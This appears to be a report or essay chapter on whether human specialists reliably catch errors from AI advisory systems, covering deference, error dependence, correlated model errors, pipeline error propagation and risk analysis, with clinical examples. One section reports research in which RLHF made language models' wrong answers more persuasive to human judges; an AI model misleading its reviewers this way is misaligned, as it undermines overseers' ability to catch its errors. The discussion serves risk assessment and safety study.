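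### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people over-rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. But CORA's users still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong, even though they had also answered first.

This remedy may also lead reviewers to reject correct recommendations. The radiology study cites research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. If physicians defend their first answer against all advice, they will resist the system's corrections as well as its errors.

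In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a language model's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning. Even after committing to their own diagnoses, the less experienced physicians improved significantly with the model's help, while the specialists did not. When the model's list lacked the right diagnosis, performance often failed to improve or got worse, so committing first did not reliably protect physicians from bad advice.

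For the antibiotic system, the hospital could ask physicians for a first answer only when an error would have severe consequences. Physicians would then lose little time on routine prescriptions and be more likely to take the step seriously.

### Is it rational to defer?

So far, accepting a wrong recommendation has counted as a failure by the reviewer. A defender of deference can object that following a system that is usually right is good judgement, and that some accepted errors are the price of a good policy. The objection has three premises:

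1. The system is right more often than the reviewer.
2. When the two disagree, the reviewer has no good way to tell which of them is right in that case.
3. The system's errors are no more harmful, on average, than the reviewer's.

If all three hold, the reviewer does least harm by accepting every recommendation.

Good evidence supports the first premise on some tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians scored 76 per cent with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. Sánchez notes that the model alone scored 92 per cent. In the radiology study, the model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. These physicians would have done better if they had deferred to the model more. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, so the premise is probably true of more tasks today.

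Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a physician working alone is right in 850. The physician would be right in 100 more cases by always deferring to the system.

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 820 | 130 |
| System wrong | 30 | 20 |

A physician who ignores the system makes 150 errors, and one who always follows it makes 50. The physician would have got 30 of those 50 cases right alone, and in an experiment all 30 would count as automation bias. But always following the system also avoids 130 errors that the physician would have made alone. If the physician can't tell the 30 cases from the 130, always following the system is the sensible choice.

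The second premise fails when the reviewer has information that the system lacks. Suppose the physician asks about past reactions to antibiotics, and the patient remembers one that is missing from the record. This happens in 30 of the 50 cases where the system is wrong and in 19 of the 950 where it is right. The system is then wrong in 30 of these 49 cases, or 61 per cent, so its overall error rate of 5 per cent is a poor guide to them. If the physician rejects all 49 recommendations and chooses the right alternative in the 30 cases where the system is wrong, the total falls from 50 errors to 39, because 30 errors are corrected and 19 are introduced.

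In most of the experiments that favour deference, physicians and the model work from the same written case, and nobody can question the patient or open another document. Physicians in practice can do both, but how much they gain from it is less certain. Sánchez lists the ability to draw out a patient's unstated circumstances and preferences as a plausible advantage that the literature in the review had not tested directly.

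The third premise fails when the system's errors cluster in severe cases. Suppose ten of the system's 50 errors could kill a patient, compared with two of the physician's 150, and count each potentially fatal error as equal to 100 minor ones. Always following the system then causes 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 units of harm, while ignoring it causes 148 + 200 = 348, so the system does about three times as much harm even though it makes a third as many errors.

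Errors cluster by type of case. Yu, Chen and colleagues tested seven language models on records of nine rare blood diseases, and all seven did poorly on the same four diseases. One was AL amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in organs such as the heart. The study did not weigh the errors by severity, but it shows why a system's average accuracy can't justify deferring to it on every patient. A hospital needs to know how accurate the system and its own physicians are on each serious type of case.

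When the two possible mistakes differ in severity, the physician should reject a recommendation if

*p* × *H*<sub>accept</sub> > (1 − *p*) × *H*<sub>reject</sub>,

where *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, *H*<sub>accept</sub> is the harm from accepting a wrong one and *H*<sub>reject</sub> is the harm from rejecting a right one. If accepting a wrong recommendation is 99 times as harmful, the physician should reject it as soon as *p* exceeds 1 per cent. Usually there is a better option than accepting or rejecting on a suspicion. Opening the scanned letter takes a few minutes and may settle whether the patient is allergic. A sensible policy therefore lets physicians defer on routine choices, and requires a specific check where an error could be fatal and the answer is available.

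Even if all three premises hold and physicians are right to defer, this does not support the argument from specialist review. A physician who accepts every recommendation has a catch rate of zero, so the risk from wrong advice is the same as if the system acted alone. The hospital may still have a good case for using the system, because the system errs less often than the physicians do. But the hospital would have to demonstrate that accuracy on its own patients, without counting the physician's signature as a safeguard.

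## Independence between the reviewer and the system

A reviewer who never defers to the system can still make the same mistakes as the system. The fourth premise of the argument from review is instead that the specialist's errors are independent of the system's. An assessor could then measure how often each fails alone and multiply the two rates to estimate how often both fail.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of a researcher who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 60 per cent. The chance that both miss a hazard is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. The paper's argument applies to human and AI errors that are only weakly correlated. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a mathematical analysis, assumes that the errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. It treats this assumption as a realistic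 starting point but says it may fail "in many real deployments".

### When an assessor can multiply the two rates

The baseline covers all cases, but the assessor needs the reviewers' error rate on the cases the system gets wrong. The two rates are equal only if reviewers err equally often whether the system is right or wrong. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and physicians are wrong in 10 per cent, so independent errors would coincide in 0.5 per cent. But physicians might err in 60 per cent of the cases where the system is wrong and in about 7 per cent of the others. Their overall error rate would still be 10 per cent, but the system and the physician would both be wrong in 3 per cent of cases, six times as many as if their errors were independent.

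In the study of CORA, the dermatology assistant, physicians working alone were wrong in 29 per cent of 736 decisions. They were wrong in 27 per cent of the decisions where CORA was right (171 of 644) and 48 per cent of those where it was wrong (44 of 92). Deference can't explain this difference, because they hadn't yet seen CORA's answers. After they saw its wrong advice, they were wrong in 61 of those 92 decisions (66 per cent). An assessor who multiplied CORA's error rate by that of the physicians working alone would have expected 27.

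Engineers call the extreme form of this problem common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann give an example in the 1980 draft of a handbook on human error for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If the technician got each calibration wrong independently once in 100 times, all three would be wrong once in a million. But suppose the technician sets up the test equipment wrongly once in 100 times. Every instrument then seems to need adjusting, and the technician misadjusts all three unless something looks suspicious. Swain and Guttmann estimate that the second adjustment alerts the technician nine times out of ten, so the probability of misadjusting all three is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is a thousand times the probability with independent errors.

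### Five levels of dependence

The final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, appeared in 1983. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), includes five formulas for the probability that a person fails at a task after an earlier failure. Each starts from *N*, the probability of failing at the task in isolation, which for an advisory system is the baseline. The table assumes a baseline of 5 per cent and applies the formulas to the 100 wrong recommendations that the hospital's antibiotic system makes in every 10,000.

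| Dependence | Probability that the reviewer fails once the system has failed | With *N* = 0.05 | Errors missed out of 100 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.05 | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.098 | 10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.186 | 19 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.525 | 53 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five into one formula,

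P = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *N*,

where *d* is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. It is as if the reviewer were certain to repeat the system's failure in a share *d* of cases and had the usual chance of failing in the rest.

When dependence is high, better reviewers therefore help very little. Training that halves their baseline miss rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent reduces missed errors only from 52.5 to about 51 per 100. Lowering dependence from high to moderate reduces them to about 19 per 100, even without this training.

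The numbers are based on judgement. Swain and Guttmann write that analysts should calculate the conditional probability from data whenever they have any, and offer the formulas for when they don't. They dropped an earlier scheme, which placed the three middle levels at about a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from *N* to 1, because the step from zero to low dependence seemed much too large. They called the replacements interim values. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used these values unchanged for more than four decades, although nobody documented a technical basis for them. In Yang and Park's own first estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, *d* ranged from 20 to 100 per cent across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so it is too early to say whether the old values are about right.

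### Choosing a level

To choose a level of dependence, an analyst asks how close the two tasks are in time and place, how closely they are related in function, and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. Dependence increases with each of these, and Swain and Guttmann advise taking the higher level when in doubt. In their tax return example, a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses. The firm can't detect the error, so dependence is complete. If the customer and the firm each prepare a return from that record, their arithmetic errors are independent. When someone checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same order, dependence on the first attempt is high, but adding from the bottom up makes it low. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic independent, but someone who misread an ambiguous instruction the day before will probably misread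 it again.

A reviewer can be independent of the system for one type of error and completely dependent on it for another, so an assessor should choose a level of dependence for each type. In the hospital, a physician who calculates the dose from the patient's weight before looking at the system's recommendation has low dependence for dosing errors. A physician who only asks whether the recommended dose looks reasonable probably has high dependence. If the physician checks allergies in the same coded list that the system uses, dependence is complete for any allergy missing from that list.

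### Objections to the formulas

*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) is about a simpler method that borrows the five levels. Whaley and Kelly warn against applying the levels uncritically, because the handbook's formulas describe small steps such as pressing buttons and turning switches. They argue that dependence is the exception between larger tasks, such as diagnosing a fault and then responding to it. It arises when people misunderstand the situation and keep misunderstanding it, and new information can end it. In one of their examples, operators at a shut-down reactor fail to notice that it is losing coolant. Later the pumps begin to malfunction and alarms go off. This is enough to make the operators reconsider, so Whaley and Kelly set the dependence of the next task at zero.

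This is a fair objection to assuming high dependence everywhere, and it means an assessor can look for whether reviewers receive new information or an alarm that prompts them to reconsider. A physician who only rereads the recommendation and its reasons has neither, while one who asks the patient about allergies gets new information.

Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that the five levels do not consistently cover the range of possible dependence. The formulas can also give impossible answers when the system often fails. In the hazard example, the AI misses 40 per cent of hazards and the researcher, working unaided, misses 20 per cent. High dependence would mean that the researcher misses 60 per cent of the hazards that the AI misses. That is 24 per cent of all hazards, which is more than the researcher's total of 20 per cent. For a reviewer who works without seeing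 the advice, the conditional probability cannot exceed *N* divided by the system's error rate.

The values reflect judgements about people who operate valves and read gauges, not people who review AI advice, so an assessor shouldn't present 0.525 as an estimate of how often physicians miss a language model's errors. The formulas are better used to test a conclusion. If a system is acceptably safe only if dependence is zero or low, the hospital needs data before it relies on review.

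With data, the assessor can turn the formula round:

*d* = (P − *N*)/(1 − *N*).

In the CORA study, *N* is 0.29. On the questions that CORA got wrong, the physicians' failure rate was 0.48 before they saw the advice, which gives a *d* of 0.26, between the handbook's moderate and high levels. After they saw the advice, the rate was 0.66, which gives a *d* of 0.52, about the high level. These estimates are considerably uncertain because CORA was wrong on only 92 decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with independence.

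### Where the dependence comes from

The hospital can't work out from *d* alone what to change. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes a newer method, developed at the same commission, in which the analyst works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the next task. One of its categories, cognitive dependency, covers tasks that rely on the same information, procedures or understanding of the situation. This category fits the review of AI advice well, and such dependence arises in at least four ways.

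The most familiar threat to independence is that the reviewer sees the advice before deciding. Experiments on over-reliance show that this can strongly affect specialists, though the size of the effect varies. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent, a smaller rise than in the CORA study, where it went from 48 to 66 per cent. People who check human work are affected too. Swain and Guttmann write that a checker who believes a colleague to be reliable often fails to "see" an error in plain view, while a checker who knows the colleague is a novice may take extra care. Reviewers might take the same care with a system known to be weak at some task, but they are unlikely to do so with one that is right 99 times out of 100.

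Hiding the system's recommendation from the reviewer does not prevent errors caused by data they share. If a bank's credit system and its loan officer both use the same incorrect entry for an applicant's income, the officer can reason independently and still reach the same wrong decision. An earlier processing step may have introduced the error.

Reviewers and systems also tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have unusual symptoms. The system and the physician each misdiagnose 40 per cent of these patients and 1 per cent of the other 900, and within each group their errors are independent. Each makes 49 errors, an overall rate of 4.9 per cent. They will both misdiagnose about 16 patients, nearly all of them with unusual symptoms, although neither has influenced the other. Multiplying their overall error rates would predict only 2.4 such patients.

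In an appendix to the NRC draft, the statistician R. G. Easterling gives the general formula for such cases:

P(both fail) = Σ P(*C*) × P(system fails | *C*) × P(reviewer fails | system fails, *C*).

Each *C* is a condition that affects both the reviewer and the system, such as an unusual case or a poor-quality scan, and the sum runs over all of these conditions. An assessor can use the formula by sorting test cases into a few groups by difficulty and calculating the product separately for each group. The groups have to reflect what is hard for reviewers as well as for the system.

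### Asking another AI

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation may ask a second language model about the case. This would be an easy and effective check if the two models' errors were independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different models tend to make the same errors. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option. On average they did so 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

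Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but choosing a different supplier did not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, even after allowing for company and design. Kim and colleagues note that another group, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in these studies are now old. Current models make fewer errors, but if the pattern has continued, their remaining errors are even more alike.

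The 60 per cent figure is how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often the second model fails when the first one has. This matters to a reviewer because a matching answer looks like confirmation. Suppose the second model is wrong on 40 of the first model's 100 errors and gives the same wrong answer on 24 of those 40. The physician then sees the correct answer in 60 cases and a different wrong answer in 16, where the disagreement still shows that something is wrong. In the other 24 cases, the physician will become more confident in a wrong recommendation. The second model is still worth consulting, as long as the physician treats its agreement as weak evidence and its disagreement as a reason to investigate.

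Some systems have several models discuss a case before giving advice. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin et al., 2026), which tested such discussions on published medical cases, cautions that pressure to reach a consensus can suppress a correct minority view. A hospital using such a system should let the physician see each model's first answer, because the useful information is where those answers differ.

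Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It overrated them more when both models came from the same company. A hospital that uses one model to grade another will therefore tend to underestimate the error rate, so it should also have specialists grade a sample of the answers.

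### Errors selected to pass review

Dependence can also come from how developers train a system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind of answers these raters approve of. This discourages only the errors that the raters notice.

Suppose a system makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. They miss 6 + 28 = 34 of the 100. The developer then trains the system on the reviewers' approvals, which removes 50 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. The system now makes 50 errors, and reviewers miss 1 + 28 = 29 of them. The hospital is a little safer, but an assessor who applied the old miss rate of 34 per cent to the 50 remaining errors would expect reviewers to miss only 17. The catch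 rate has fallen from 66 to 42 per cent, although the reviewers have not changed.

Worse, training on approval can also make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's answers before and after this kind of training. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs, and the judges had three to ten minutes per answer. The training made the answers more persuasive but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The models were small by today's standards and the judges were short of time, so these figures shouldn't be applied to physicians and a current system. But the mechanism requires only that reviewers sometimes approve wrong answers and that a developer trains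 on their approval.

Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Training on approval would reward such explanations, though the study did not concern training. A hospital can create this problem by letting the vendor retrain the antibiotic system on which recommendations its physicians accepted. It would do better to supply cases where laboratory results or later events have established the right treatment, although these cases are fewer and arrive weeks later, and sometimes nobody learns which treatment was right. After any retraining on approvals, the hospital should measure the catch rate again with errors from the new version.

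### Designs that restore some independence

A blind first reading, in which the reviewer decides before seeing the advice, keeps only that first decision independent of the system. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners estimated cancer risk and then gave an AI's estimate an average weight of about 0.54, slightly more than they gave their own. The hospital therefore needs a rule for when the reviewer and the system disagree, such as consulting a colleague or rechecking the record.

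Judging by the CORA figures, a rule triggered by disagreement would have flagged at least 219 of 736 decisions, or 30 per cent. These include 48 on which the physician was right and CORA wrong, out of CORA's 92 errors, and 171 on which CORA was right and the physician wrong. The rule would also have flagged any decisions on which both were wrong in different ways. Reviewing the flagged cases would be useful, since somebody was wrong each time. But the physician would also have to work out every case unaided, so the hospital would lose most of the time that the system was supposed to save.

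A specialist who forms an opinion before seeing the system's recommendation need not lose the benefits of using the system. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

Checking a separate data source can reveal an error in the record, which a blind reading of the same record cannot. A physician can ask the patient about allergies, and a loan officer can ask the applicant for a payslip. If the allergy question takes a minute, asking it for all 10,000 recommendations takes physicians about 167 hours. The hospital can reduce this by having them ask only when the system recommends penicillin or a related drug. The source also has to be independent of the record, because a pharmacy database that copies its allergy list from the hospital record every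 night will lack any allergy missing from that record.

The most expensive design adds a second reviewer who sees neither the advice nor the first reviewer's decision. This roughly doubles the specialist time, and the benefit is smaller than multiplying the reviewers' miss rates would suggest. Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment in which experienced inspectors of electronic equipment found 45 per cent of the defects in a first inspection and about another 15 per cent of the total in each of the next two. If each inspection had independently caught 45 per cent of the defects, the total found would have been 70 per cent after two inspections and 83 per cent after three, instead of about 60 and 75. The defects that remained were probably the hardest to see.

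Swain and Guttmann give a later checker even less credit when that checker knows others have already checked the work. For routine checks with a written list, they estimate that the first checker misses 10 per cent of errors and the second misses half of those. Together the two miss 5 per cent, five times as many as independent checkers would. Swain and Guttmann give a third checker no credit. Whaley and Kelly add that dependence is likely when the checker knows and trusts the person who did the work and doesn't have to fill in a form.

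These designs address different sources of dependence, so the hospital should choose based on the error it most needs to prevent. If a patient's penicillin allergy appears only in a scanned letter, a second physician who reads the same coded list will miss it too, even if they reason independently. Asking the patient one question might be enough. If the patient has a rare infection that most physicians would misdiagnose, the patient can't supply the answer, and a second general physician will often make the same mistake as the first. In that case, the hospital needs a reviewer with different training, such as an infectious disease specialist, who assesses the case before seeing the system's recommendation.

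## Errors that pass from step to step

A reviewer can stop an error only if it leaves a trace in what the reviewer sees. The fifth premise of the argument from review is that errors leave this trace. This is plausible when a system does one thing, such as suggesting a finding on an X-ray that the radiologist can also look at. But many advisory systems are pipelines, in which each step uses the output of the one before, and the specialist often sees only the last output.

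Suppose the hospital connects its antibiotic system to a microphone at the bedside. Five programs now run one after another:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the conversation.
2. A language model summarises the transcript and the patient's record.
3. A third program extracts facts from the summary, such as allergies and weight, and enters them in fields.
4. A scoring program estimates the patient's risks from those fields.
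5. The last program recommends a drug and a dose.

The physician asks about allergies, and the patient answers, "No reaction to penicillin that I know of." A trolley rattles past, and the "no" is missing from the transcript. The summary then mentions a reaction to penicillin, the allergy field lists "penicillin", the risk score for an allergic reaction is high, and the last program recommends a drug from another family. That would be good advice for a patient with a penicillin allergy, but this patient doesn't have one and may get a drug that works less well or has worse side effects.

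A physician who compares the recommendation with the guideline will find that they agree. The physician who asked the question may remember the answer, but a colleague who takes over from them an hour later can see only what is on the screen.

In an example from *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a patient says they don't see a larger circular rash, which can be a sign of Lyme disease. With background noise, the transcript loses the "don't", so a symptom the patient denied could enter the note as a finding.

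### How the errors add up

If each of *n* steps goes wrong independently with probability *e*, the share of cases with at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Five steps that are each wrong 2 per cent of the time give a flawed result in 9.6 per cent of cases. If the reviewer catches 65 per cent of errors, 3.4 per cent of cases remain flawed.

But suppose the reviewer catches 65 per cent of the errors from the last step and only 10 per cent of those from earlier steps, because the earlier ones are harder to see. In 10,000 cases, about 776 contain an error from the first four steps, and another 184 contain one from the last step only. The reviewer misses about 699 of the first group and 65 of the second, so 7.6 per cent of all cases remain flawed. The overall catch rate is 21 per cent, but an assessor who planted errors only in the final recommendations would have measured 65 per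 cent.

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe, a program that records a consultation and writes the note, got 46 of 2,160 data points (2 per cent) wrong. One of the errors changed a prawn allergy to "nil known". An error rate of 2 per cent is plausible for a single fact but may be too low for a whole patient, because a recommendation can depend on several facts. If it depends on ten and the errors are independent, at least one fact is wrong in 18 per cent of cases.

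The steps may also fail on the same patients. If all five failed on the same cases, 2 per cent of results would be flawed, compared with 10 per cent if they never failed on the same case. Overlap therefore reduces the number of flawed results but concentrates the errors in fewer patients. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites research in which transcription errors fell disproportionately on people with speech disorders, psychiatric presentations or non-native accents. A hospital with many such patients can't rely on an average error rate measured elsewhere.

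### What later steps do with an error

The simple calculation assumes that every error survives to the end. Some don't, so a better estimate of the share of flawed decisions is

Σ *e*<sub>*i*</sub> × *s*<sub>*i*</sub> × (1 − *c*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the error rate of step *i*, *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of its errors that survive the later steps, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the reviewer's catch rate for them. (The sum counts a case with two errors twice, which matters little when errors are rare.) If 60 per cent of the errors from the first four steps survive, about 5 per cent of the hospital's cases remain flawed after review, compared with 7.6 per cent if all of them do.

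The 60 per cent is close to what Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) found in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. They staged five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, in which the interpreter made 20 scripted errors. Two commercial AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. These included most of the errors in interpreting the patient's words (8 and 10 out of 10), but few of those in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). In one case the interpreter left out that a child wheezed, but one scribe recorded the wheeze, apparently from the Spanish.

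Other errors got worse as they passed from step to step. One patient said they didn't hear well and had a ringing in one ear, and the interpreter passed on only the ringing. One scribe then wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", so the omission became a false statement. A reader of that note has no reason to ask about the patient's hearing. The percentages are rough because there were only 20 errors.

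A small loss of accuracy at the first step can also do disproportionate damage. Jiang and colleagues added noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Steady background noise, such as traffic or the hum of an office, raised the share of wrong words by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe outputs. A language model graded the outputs against a physician-checked reference, so the exact rates are uncertain. Even so, a vendor's word error rate is a poor guide to the safety of the recommendation, because a lost "um" and a lost "no" count equally.

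Later steps can also lose a "no" that the transcript got right. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 per cent of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not". The questions were designed to test negation, so a model that summarises patient notes will fail far less often. But the problem does occur in medical pipelines. *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a system for listing possible diagnoses, reports 26 cases in which the software turned a symptom the patient had explicitly denied into a positive finding and counted it as evidence.

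A better model at the end of the chain doesn't necessarily reduce the harm from earlier errors. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), stronger language models answered more spoken questions correctly, but speech recognition errors lowered their accuracy about as much as they lowered that of weaker models. If the transcript omits a spoken "no", a later step that works only from the transcript has nothing to recover it from.

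Whether an error spreads to later steps depends heavily on its type. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error at the start of each chain of three to seven steps, in 750 runs with a Claude model. Three kinds of error, including false information in the shared context, corrupted every later step. When a calculation tool failed, the model did the calculation itself, and the failure affected no later step.

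Researchers also disagree about whether early or late errors do more harm. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced most unrecoverable failures to a bad plan in the first step. But in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a small model doing school arithmetic lost 52 per cent accuracy when a number was altered in its fourth and last step, and 15 per cent when one was altered in its second. These findings are compatible because an early error leaves more chances for correction but affects every later step if nothing corrects it. An assessor therefore has to measure *s*<sub>*i*</sub> for each step and each important type of error.

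### Linked components as one system

Testing each component separately would miss most of these errors. The speech recogniser's makers can show that it gets nearly every word right, and the last program's makers can show that it follows the guideline.

The European Commission applies similar reasoning in its draft guidelines on Annex III of the AI Act. Paragraph 75 treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Suppose a benefits office uses one program to transcribe interviews, a second to extract the applicant's income and a third to assess eligibility. The whole chain is high-risk, and the transcription program can't get the exemption for narrow procedural tasks that it might qualify for on its own. The Commission says this is meant to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting up a system, and it extends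 the principle to AI agents that work together.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A program that transcribes the same interviews only for the office's archive would probably be exempt. The program would lose that exemption if somebody later connected the archive to the eligibility program.

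In *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the law firm Pinsent Masons welcomes the rule as a helpful signal for systems made of interacting modules. A practical difficulty remains when the components come from different companies, because the company that combines them may know little about how each one fails.

### A good plan for the wrong target

Radiotherapy departments have dealt with this kind of chain for years. Staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, a step called contouring. They add a margin around the target to allow for movement, and planning software then works out how to aim the beams. AI now does much of the contouring, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* counts it among the most mature uses of AI in the field.

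*Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) describes a year's use of such software at an Australian hospital. The software needed little correction for most organs and halved the time that staff spent contouring them. But in one case nobody replaced the software's default name for a group of lymph nodes with the hospital's own, which would have included the dose level. The plan then gave the nodes less radiation than the physician had prescribed, an error that even a perfect outline would not have prevented.

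*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a final review finds such errors. The study used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. A user enters the dose and the margins, and the software does the contouring and planning. The researchers made plans for 20 prostate cancer patients and deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong margin or both for five of them. The wrong margin was 3 millimetres in every direction, where the protocol required 4 to 6.

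The plans with the wrong margin met their goals for the target the software had been given. For the prostate, 98 per cent of the target had to receive at least 57 gray (the unit of radiation dose), and the median was 59.0 gray. The median for the target with the correct margin was 56.2 gray, which is below the goal.

Five medical physicists then reviewed the plans. They caught about 80 per cent of the wrong doses and never flagged a correct one. Two of them didn't check the margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught every margin error but also flagged 37, 69 and 87 per cent of the plans with correct margins. Margins are difficult to measure by hand, and different programs draw them slightly differently.

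This is a small study from one hospital, but it tests the fifth premise directly. A physicist can spot a dose error by comparing the dose with the prescription. A margin error also appears on the screen, but even a specialist looking for it can't reliably tell it from a correct margin. The premise holds for some errors in a plan and fails for others, so an assessor can't accept or reject it for a system as a whole.

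### Listing what can go wrong

Radiotherapy teams mostly search for such errors with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team maps the process, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores every failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and how hard it is to detect. The traditional method multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest products first. For the hospital's pipeline, part of the list might look like this:

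| Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary gives the wrong date for an old X-ray | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Summary leaves out a severe penicillin allergy | 3 | 10 | 8 | 240 |
| Transcript drops the "no" before "reaction to penicillin" | 4 | 6 | 9 | 216 |

The wrong date ranks first, ahead of the missing allergy, which could kill the patient. The scores are ordinal, so they give an order but don't measure how far apart the levels are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 3, but nobody has established that it is 3.3 times as bad. The team could relabel the top of the severity scale as 20 without changing the order of severity, and the missing allergy's score would jump to 480. Because the ranking depends on such arbitrary labels, it is a weak basis for deciding what to fix.

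Real assessments have the same problem. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* scored an earlier version of the Radiation Planning Assistant. A physician's failure to review the plan comprehensively had the maximum severity of 10 and a product of 300. It ranked below a wrong position of the jaws, the metal blocks that shape the beam, which had a severity of 7 and a product of 420.

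*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) compares multiplying the scores with "action priority", a car-industry method that replaces the product with a table giving severity the most weight and detectability the least. Nine physicists scored 63 failures. Multiplication, combined with a rule that selects anything with a severity of 8 or more, marked 30 of them as high-risk, and action priority marked seven. The shorter list is easier to act on, but one of the failures it left out was treating a patient with a badly wrong version of the plan, which had a severity of 9. Giving detectability little weight is also a drawback for a pipeline whose main weakness is that errors are hard to notice. A hospital that has measured how often errors occur and are caught should use those rates instead of scores.

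Even so, the list is worth writing because it makes people think about every step. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes an analysis that found 290 possible failures in the use of an automated contouring and planning tool. The largest group was in the steps where people edit, review and upload the contours.

The list will be incomplete, though. In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) revisited their own list after a German hospital had used AI-driven radiotherapy for a year. Staff had recorded 126 irregularities and caught most of them before treatment. In 24 of them, the software had suggested an inadequate target outline. The original list included many of the problems but not all. Two of the six highest-ranked risks in the new list came from steps the hospital had added since the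 first analysis. In *Assess and mitigate risk*, NHS Scotland's Right Decision Service tells developers of decision support tools to keep updating the list after a tool goes live.

### Following one error through the safeguards

An FMEA usually looks at one failure at a time. An event tree follows a single failure forward and splits into branches wherever something could stop it. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that outcome. For 100 transcripts that drop the "no" before "reaction to penicillin", the main branch might run as follows:

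| Event | Stopped here | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript drops the "no" | | 100 |
| A later step restores the right meaning (40%) | 40 | 60 |
| The physician notices (10%) | 6 | 54 |
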